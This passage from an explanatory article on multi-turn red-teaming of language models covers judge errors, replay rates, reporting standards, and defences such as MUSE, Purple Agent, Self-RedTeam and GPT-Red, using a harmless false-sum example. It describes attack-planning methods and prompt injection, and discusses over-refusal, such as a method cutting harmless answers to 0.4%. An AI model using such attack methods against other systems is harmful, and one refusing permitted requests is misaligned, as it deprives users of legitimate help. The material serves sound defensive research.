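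The two Grok results are easier to interpret because they come from the same model and test. Turning reasoning on halved the multi-turn success rate, so a comparison of planning methods has to keep the target's settings fixed as well as its version.

### How search magnifies judge errors

If a judge wrongly reports success on only 2% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 21.5% over 12 replies and 86% over 96, the number of replies in the beam search by Jao and Lampinen. Most searches of that size would appear to succeed even if the target never showed the behaviour.

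A real judge's mistakes aren't independent. It may score 20 nearly identical replies the same way, which makes the chance of at least one false success smaller than the formula suggests. But a search that follows high scores will keep returning to any kind of reply that the judge wrongly scores as a success, so the error rate on the branches it explores can rise well above 2%.

False successes also make up a larger share of reported successes when real ones are rare, so a judge that is good enough for a weak target can be nearly useless for a strong one. Suppose the judge detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of other replies. If the behaviour appears in 5% of replies, about 70% of the reported successes are real. If it appears in 0.5% of replies, only about 18% are.

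Judges can also distort comparisons between targets. For a single attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two targets both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It reports 60% for one and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. They cite a real case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering for a harmful one, though this seldom happened with other models. They recommend checking the judge separately for each target and each attack method.

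Zhang and colleagues measured how budgets and judges together affect the results of five multi-turn methods. The last column of the table uses the strict conditions described earlier, with at most ten interactions and agreement between three judges. The other columns relax one or both of these conditions. All results are for GPT-5.

| Method | Original budget, own judge | Equal budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Equal budget, three judges |
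|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo moves from last place to second, and Foot-in-the-Door from second to last. The budget made little difference to Foot-in-the-Door, but most of its successes no longer counted when the other judges had to agree. Requiring agreement also excludes some real successes. If three judges each catch 90% of them independently, all three will agree on only 73%.

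A remedy that takes fewer resources is to keep one judge for choosing branches during the search and have a second judge check the successes it reports. If both have a 2% false-positive rate and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a false success over 96 replies falls from 86% to about 4%. If the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance doesn't fall at all. Two judges built on the same model, or given the same instructions, may be closer to the second case.

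For this reason, it can help to use different kinds of judges. A judge that uses keyword rules takes very little compute to run on every branch, but it might count a reply that quotes 43 only to correct it. A language model judge would catch many of these mistakes but make others.

Human reviewers should read the attacks the judge marked as successful, along with a random sample of the failures, without knowing which method produced them. If they check only the successes, they will find false positives but not the cases the judge missed. That would put a method at a disadvantage if its real successes were harder for the judge to recognise.

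### Partial and complete successes in AMT-X

Judges disagree partly because they count different things as success. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, tried to make the criteria explicit with a checklist. Three models from different families act as a jury. One grades the reply, another challenges the grade, and a third defends it. After two rounds, they vote on each item. Three items are critical: whether the harmful answer is complete, whether it contains real values rather than placeholders, and whether it gives specific details that someone could act on. The lenient success rate counts replies that pass at least one of these three items, and the strict rate counts only those that pass all three.

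They tested six models on seven goals, which makes 42 attacks, and ran the whole test three times.

| Run | Lenient success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 66.7% |
| B | 97.6% | 69.0% |
| C | 97.6% | 78.6% |

Between a fifth and a third of the attacks were partial successes, which a single success rate would not have shown. The strict success rate also varied by 12 percentage points between runs with identical settings. A researcher who ran each planning method once on these 42 attacks could easily mistake a difference of that size for a benefit of planning.

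The checklist makes the standard clear, but the jury can still misapply it. The same jury scored each turn during the conversation and guided the attacker's next steps, so the attacker could learn to exploit the jury's mistakes. In a small pilot that compared the jury's verdicts with human labels, the jury flagged harmless material somewhat too often. One of its three members was also one of the six targets.

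Shen and colleagues also varied how many of the attack's five phases they ran. The lenient success rate was 28.6% when they stopped after the second phase, 35.7% after the third, and 97.6% after the fourth, the same as for all five. The longer attacks had more turns, and the early phases mostly prepare for a request that comes later. The results therefore show that the plan needs its later steps, but not that a tester who planned only one turn at a time would have done worse with the same number of turns.

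### Replaying what the search found

A successful conversation may have depended on a lucky reply, so the tester needs to rerun it from the first prompt. The replay rate is the share of these reruns that succeed.

Replaying the prompts turns an adaptive plan into a fixed one. If the target's second reply differs from the original, the third prompt may no longer make sense, so a low replay rate can mean that the plan has to adapt. Running the whole method again on the same goal measures how reliably it finds some way to succeed, which is what a tester needs to know when comparing planning methods. A developer who wants to fix a particular failure needs the replay rate instead.

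Jain and colleagues took the messages from 62 successful trials and sent each series three more times to each of three targets. On the original target, 67.2% of the replays succeeded (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 75.8%), compared with 11.8% on the other targets. Each replay could also include the trial's earlier unsuccessful messages, which gave it extra chances to succeed. But every message went to a fresh session, so a replay could not fail because an earlier reply had changed, as it could in a real conversation.

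Attacks transferred much more often in one direction than the other, so a single transfer rate would be misleading. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 replays, but attacks found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

A few replays can't rule out a rare failure by the target. If an attack path doesn't work in any of 20 replays, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, using a 95% confidence bound. A much lower rate might matter for a product with millions of users. A finding that doesn't replay is still an example of what the target can do, as long as a person has confirmed it.

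### What a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Readers usually can't correct for this unless the researchers logged each attempt separately. The next table lists the details a reader needs to interpret a test of planning, with invented entries for the test on false sums.

| Detail | Example |
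|---|---|
| Depth | Looks two turns ahead; conversations last at most five turns |
| Branching | Three candidate prompts per turn, one reply to each |
| Budget | 60 target calls per sum, including abandoned branches; tester and judge tokens listed separately |
| Rollback | Allowed to any earlier turn |
| Judge validation | Two people labelled 300 replies from each method; the judge caught 91% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2% of failures |
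| Replay rate | 20 replays of each successful path at normal settings; 46% succeeded |
| Uncertainty | Three full runs on 200 sums, with confidence intervals that treat each sum as one unit |

Rollback belongs in the table because many real users and attackers don't have it. A person using a chat application may be able to edit an earlier message, but someone talking to a company's customer-service bot usually can't. A success that needed 15 rollbacks shows that a failure exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how often people would run into it.

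A graph of success against budget is more useful than a single success rate. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, the success rate was still rising after 15 attempts, so a different limit would have given a different rate. With a graph, readers can compare methods at the budget that matters to them and check whether one does better only because it ran for longer.

According to Conley and Chang, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and the EU's AI Act both call for adversarial or robustness testing, but neither specifies whether to use single prompts or conversations. Conley and Chang suggest that buyers require vendors to publish the rates for both, and that a gap of more than 15 percentage points trigger a manual review. Eight of their 15 models had gaps that large. But the rule could flag a model simply because its multi-turn test allowed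 more attempts than its single-turn test.

Developers disclose some of these details. Conley and Chang wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic's public Risk Reports were a step towards more openness but focused on catastrophic capabilities and did not give separate results for single prompts and conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* paper, published in July, plots success against the number of target queries and includes independent attempts as a baseline. But it identifies the target in that experiment only as a GPT-5-series model and the tester only as an internal model, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

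## Using planned attacks to improve defences

When a search finds a path to unwanted behaviour, a developer can train the target on it, most obviously by teaching it a better reply to the last prompt. In the two-turn example, follow-up X, which asks whether the sum was 43, succeeded 40% of the time after the target had given a worked example of carrying. Suppose training lowers this to 5% and changes nothing else. The best fixed plan, opening B then X, would then succeed 5% of the time instead of 22.5%, so a developer who replays only that plan would think the problem was nearly solved.

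A tester who searches again will choose the worksheet (opening A), which still has a 22% chance of success, well above 5%. Opening B now has a 15% chance, because Y has become the better follow-up to a worked example. The repair has therefore reduced the tester's chance of success only from 30% to 22%. To measure how well a repair works, the developer has to run a new search against the changed target.

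Training on an earlier turn can achieve more. Most of the worksheet's value comes from the 30% of conversations in which the target hedges. If training reduces hedging to 5%, the value of opening A falls to 0.12, and the target is also less exposed to undiscovered follow-ups. With both repairs, the tester's best opening is worth 0.15. But hedging isn't a failure in itself, and a target that never hedged would also be overconfident when a worksheet was ambiguous.

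### How MUSE chooses the turns to repair

*MUSE* combines an attack search, MUSE-A, with a training method, MUSE-D. The search builds a tree of conversations up to five turns long. After each reply, it also sends the target the original harmful question, with the conversation so far as context, and GPT-4o judges the answer. A conversation ends with a reward of 1 at the first unsafe answer, or receives 0 if there is none. As in other Monte Carlo tree searches, this reward is added to the total for every turn along the path. A turn's total reward, $Q$, divided by its number of visits, $N$, is the share of conversations through that turn that ended in an unsafe answer.

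MUSE-D trains on the unsafe answers at the end of successful conversations. It also trains on any earlier turn where $Q/N$ exceeds a threshold, even if the target's reply at that turn was harmless.

| Turn | Target's reply | $Q/N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains carrying correctly | 0.10 |
| 2 | Says that answer keys are usually reliable | 0.15 |
| 3 | Accepts that the key's 43 is probably right | 0.60 |
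| 4 | Affirms that 17 + 25 = 43 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the developer would train on turns three and four. Turn three is also where the risk rose most, but the threshold doesn't measure increases. If the target had stayed at 0.60 for two more turns before complying, those turns would have qualified too. Comparing each ratio with the one before it would identify the reply that raised the risk most.

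The ratio is also unreliable for turns with few visits, since a turn has a ratio of 1 if the search visited it once and succeeded. *MUSE* gives the threshold as 5, which can't be right because every reward is 0 or 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1. Anyone repeating the method would have to choose a new value.

For each selected turn, the model writes a safer version of its reply. Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply to another. Its loss is

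$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid c)} - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid c)}\right)\right]$

where $c$ is the conversation up to the reply, $y^{+}$ is the safer version and $y^{-}$ is the original. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.69 for each pair. With *MUSE*'s setting of $\beta = 0.4$, doubling the probability of the safer reply and halving that of the original lowers it to about 0.45.

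When the model writes the safer reply, its instructions include the harmful question the conversation was leading to. An ordinary user could send the same early prompts with no harmful aim and would then get the more guarded reply.

### Safety and usefulness after training

*MUSE* collected its training conversations by attacking Llama-3-8B, then used them to train that model and two others. The table gives the success rates of three multi-turn attacks on HarmBench before and after training. "DPO" is the standard method, and "MUSE-D" adds the risky earlier turns. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary conversation out of 10.

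| Model | Training | Chain of Attack | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 11.0% | 14.0% | 36.0% | 7.14 |
| | DPO | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 6.96 |
| | MUSE-D | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 6.71 |
| Llama-3-70B | None | 11.0% | 13.0% | 44.5% | 7.98 |
| | DPO | 3.5% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 7.98 |
| | MUSE-D | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 7.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 39.0% | 57.0% | 78.5% | 7.96 |
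| | DPO | 20.0% | 38.5% | 54.5% | 7.99 |
| | MUSE-D | 16.5% | 14.5% | 47.5% | 7.83 |

Standard DPO accounts for most of the improvement on the two Llama models. Adding the earlier turns lowered MUSE-A's success on Llama-3-8B by another two percentage points, which would be four requests out of 200. They helped most clearly on Qwen, where ActorAttack's success fell from 38.5% to 14.5%. The earlier turns also add training examples, so part of that gain may come from the extra data.

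Qwen remained vulnerable to MUSE-A, perhaps because its training conversations contained Llama's replies rather than its own. The natural next step would be to look for Qwen's remaining weaknesses and train it on those. *MUSE* ran only one round of training and names repeated rounds as future work.

*MUSE* reports no statistically significant loss of ability. Scores in mathematics, general knowledge and science mostly changed little, although Qwen lost two points in mathematics. But the MT-Bench score fell on all three models, including by 0.43 on Llama-3-8B, which had the largest safety gain relative to its baseline. The most likely side effect of training a model to be guarded early in a conversation is that it refuses harmless requests more often, and none of the four benchmarks measures this.

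### A defender that plans for the follow-up

The target can also look ahead when it chooses a reply. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, describe this as a Stackelberg game in which the target commits to a reply before the tester responds. The target chooses its reply, $y$, by working out the best follow-up, $q^{*}(y)$, that each reply would allow:

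$y^{*} \in \arg\max_{y} \; U(s, y, q^{*}(y)) \qquad q^{*}(y) = \arg\max_{q} \; W(s, y, q)$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far, $U$ is the value to the target and $W$ is the value to the tester. In the arithmetic example, the target would choose the same replies as under minimax, because the tester's gain there is always the target's loss.

Looking ahead can change which reply seems safest. In Han and Zhu's example, the target declines a request but offers a related, safer topic. That reply avoids a failure at that turn, but the tester can use the new topic for a follow-up that succeeds.

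No one can list every prompt and reply, so Han and Zhu approximate the game with the "Purple Agent", named for combining an attacking red team with a defending blue one. It uses rapidly-exploring random trees, a method from robotics that explores a large space by repeatedly extending a tree towards random points. Their experiment repeats these steps:

1. The attacking side samples a prompt, finds the most similar one already in the tree, and writes a new prompt between the two.
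2. The Purple Agent compares the new prompt with every prompt it has stored as dangerous. If one is very similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.94 or more), it blocks the new prompt.
3. Otherwise, the target answers. If the answer is unsafe, the Purple Agent stores the prompt as dangerous.
4. If the answer is safe, the Purple Agent tries several prompts that an attacker might send next and stores any that succeed.

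The search for nearby attacks prepares the defence for later prompts but doesn't change the answer the target has just given. Although the theory describes a conversation, the algorithm as written sends the target each prompt without the earlier turns.

Han and Zhu ran the attack with and without the Purple Agent, five times per setting. They used a basic version of the attack and a stronger one that plays out several steps ahead and favours the branches with the most successes. The table gives the average number of successful attacks in 100 rounds.

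| Target | Basic attack, undefended | Basic attack, defended | Stronger attack, undefended | Stronger attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.2 | 19.4 | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 29.4 | 7.4 | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.2 | 14.2 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

Fewer attacks succeeded in every comparison, but on Llama the drop under the stronger attack was smaller than the variation between runs. The defence also had an advantage that it wouldn't have in practice, because it predicted attacks with the same kind of search that produced them.

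With 200 rounds on DeepSeek-V3, the Purple Agent reduced the stronger attack's successes from 79.0 to 39.4 while blocking only about 19 prompts. Those blocks can directly account for at most about half of the reduction, so the rest must have a different cause, such as the search changing course after a block. Han and Zhu take the low number of blocks as a sign that the defence is precise and spares ordinary users. But every prompt in the experiment came from an attack, so the count doesn't show how many harmless prompts the Purple Agent would block.

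### The cost of needless refusal

The game also gives the target no reward for being helpful. The target scores −1 if the tester succeeds and 0 otherwise, whether it gave a safe and helpful answer or blocked the request, so a target that refuses everything gets the best possible score. Looking further ahead strengthens the case for refusing, because it reveals more ways an answer could help the tester succeed.

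Adding a penalty for needless refusal changes this. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the people who ask how carrying works are testers, and the rest are ordinary users. If a successful attack costs 1, the expected cost of a reply is

$\rho v + (1 - \rho)c$

where $v$ is the success rate of the tester's best follow-up and $c$ is the cost of the reply to an ordinary user. The values of $v$ in the next table come from the earlier example and the values of $c$ are invented. A worked example is the most helpful reply, the general rule is slightly less helpful, and a refusal is much less so.

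| Reply | $v$ | $c$ | Cost if 5% are testers | Cost if 15% are testers | Cost if 50% are testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.40 | 0 | **0.020** | 0.060 | 0.200 |
| General rule | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.029 | **0.047** | 0.110 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.085 | **0.050** |

The target's best reply is the worked example when fewer than about 9% of the people asking are testers, the general rule when between about 9% and 29% are, and refusal when more than about 29% are. If refusal carried no penalty, it would be the best reply in all three columns.

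The result depends on how bad a failure is compared with a refusal. Refusing to explain carrying is a large loss compared with affirming one false sum, but for a request about a dangerous pathogen, refusing would become the better choice much sooner. The result also depends on $\rho$, which the target has to infer from the conversation. Han and Zhu's game omits this problem because it has only an attacker and a defender, and no ordinary users.

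### Training the tester and target together

A tester that stays the same while the target improves will eventually stop finding failures. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, which avoids this by training one model as both attacker and defender. Each game lasts one turn, with one prompt and one reply. The defender loses points for giving a harmful reply or refusing a harmless request, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

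The next table shows the effect on four models. The attack success rate is measured on adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. XSTest includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4o's.

| Model | Attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 87.2% → 89.0% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
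| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 95.6% → 96.3% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 92.4% → 94.9% | 24.7% → 21.4% |

All four models became safer without refusing more of the harmless XSTest prompts. On harmless prompts written to look like attacks, the share they answered fell by one to five percentage points. The penalty for refusal seems to matter. LLM-LAT, another method in the same paper, nearly eliminated harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B, but it also cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

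A model can also answer harmless requests badly. When Qwen2.5-14B trained on the game alone, it answered 97.1% of the harmless XSTest prompts, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. The results in the table come from a version that also trained on ordinary conversations. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time against that version, compared with 50.5% against a defender trained on fixed attacks and the same kind of ordinary conversations. The changing attacker therefore improved the defence, while the ordinary conversations preserved the quality of the answers.

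La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, argue that using one model for both roles weakens the attacks. The two roles share the same weights, so any update that improves the defender also changes the attacker. If $J_A$ is the attacker's objective, $J_D$ is the defender's and $\eta$ is the size of the update, a small step that improves the defender changes the attacker's objective by approximately

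$\eta \, \langle \nabla J_A, \nabla J_D \rangle$

The term in angle brackets measures how much the updates that would improve each role point in the same direction. The attacker can't adapt independently, and La Malfa and colleagues expect the model to become self-consistent instead of finding its worst failures.

Their alternative, anchored bipolicy self-play, freezes the original model and trains a small, separate set of added weights for each role. Its games also consist of one prompt and one reply. On Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, they report better safety than Self-RedTeam at the two smaller sizes and competitive results at 14 billion, with no loss of reasoning ability. Their attackers also had a success rate about 10% higher than Self-RedTeam's when each attacked the other's defender, and about 15% higher against the original Qwen model. These results suggest that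 sharing weights does limit the attacker. Self-RedTeam's attacks were still much more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. No tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's.

AdvGame, another system that trains an attacker and a defender together, drops the rule that one side's gain must equal the other's loss. This lets a developer reward the defender for being helpful without automatically rewarding the attacker for making it unhelpful. A judge compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one alone, which may make the reward harder to exploit. In the reported experiments, the defender became both more helpful and more resistant to attack.

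GPT-Red, the system by Wallace and colleagues, applies self-play on a much larger scale, with about as much computation as OpenAI uses to train a production model with reinforcement learning. Most of its training is on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Some is on conversations of several turns, but Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less practice with these. The defender has to resist the attack and also complete its original task, so it can't earn full reward by stopping work.

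In a controlled experiment, defenders improved fastest and ended up most robust when they trained against an attacker that was also learning. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red attacked the finished model in a set of prompt-injection scenarios that it had not trained on, and succeeded less than 4% of the time. Earlier models did worse, but they differed from GPT-5.6 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues say their evaluations cover needless refusal, but they report no figures for it.

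### Equilibrium in theory and in training

Self-RedTeam includes a proof that the defender's replies are all safe at any Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, scoring −1. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so at equilibrium the defender's average score would be no higher than −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so the original strategies could not be an equilibrium.

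The proof depends on the defender always being able to refuse without loss, and La Malfa and colleagues show that refusing everything can itself be an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no reply scores above 0, the defender gains nothing by answering. A perfectly helpful and safe defender can also be in equilibrium with such an attacker. The theorem therefore covers both a useless model and an ideal one, so a developer can't use it to predict which of them training will produce.

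Training may not reach an equilibrium. The proof describes what would be true at one, and the paper states that the proof doesn't guarantee training will converge. Each update makes a small change based on the latest batch of attacks, so a defender could learn to resist new attacks while forgetting how to resist old ones. GPT-Red's training offers some evidence against this kind of endless cycling, since later versions of the attacker were generally better against all versions of the defender, including early ones. This shows that the attacker improved steadily, but not that either side had run out of better strategies.

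Even a true equilibrium would apply only to the game's prompts and definition of safety. If the judge misclassifies a harmful reply as safe, the game won't penalise the defender for giving it. And in a game with one prompt and one reply, the defender never encounters a conversation that builds over five turns.

Han and Zhu use a weaker condition, a local equilibrium, which looks only at prompts similar to the current one. If the current prompt is safe, the condition is

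$\bar{v} \le \varepsilon$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average success rate of nearby prompts and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The trouble is that a tester needs only one success. If one nearby prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average is 0.01, but a tester who tries all 100 will succeed. As evidence of equilibrium, Han and Zhu present a plot in which the successful attacks are sparse and isolated once the Purple Agent is active. A plot with fewer successes would look sparser in any case, and the stronger attack still succeeded about 39 times in 200 rounds.

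### Testing the defence with a different planner

A defence learns from the conversations that its training attacker finds, so its success against that attacker may not predict its success against others. Self-RedTeam's single-turn training of Qwen models is the clearest example. X-Teaming, which plans conversations over several turns, succeeded against the original models 76% to 88% of the time. After the training, it still succeeded 62% of the time on the 3B model, 80% on the 7B and 66% on the 14B. By contrast, the training halved the success rate of PAIR, a single-prompt attack, on the 3B and 14B models and cut it by 39% on the 7B.

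Training only on multi-turn attacks can also leave a model vulnerable to other kinds of attack. MUSE-D, which trained only on multi-turn attacks, reduced PAIR's success rate on Llama-3-70B from 22% to 0%. But an attack that disguises requests as computer code still succeeded 48.5% of the time, down from 59%. On Qwen, an attack using other languages succeeded 75% of the time before training and 75.5% after.

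Training an attacker against several defenders can help by producing a wider range of attacks. GPT-Red's developers found that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When it faced nine different defenders, it learned attacks suited to each one, many of which didn't work on the others. A defender trained on only one of those sets of attacks could remain vulnerable to the rest.

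Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on whole types of task that they had left out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. It also resisted every attack in a collection written by people, after a human reviewer corrected one grading error. However, that collection was fixed, so its writers could not adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

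A developer can get a stricter test by keeping one planning method out of training and then using it to search for attacks on the finished model, with the same budget as before. The same evaluation should include harmless conversations that begin like the attacks. In the arithmetic example, a student could ask how carrying works and then ask for help with a real misprint in their textbook.
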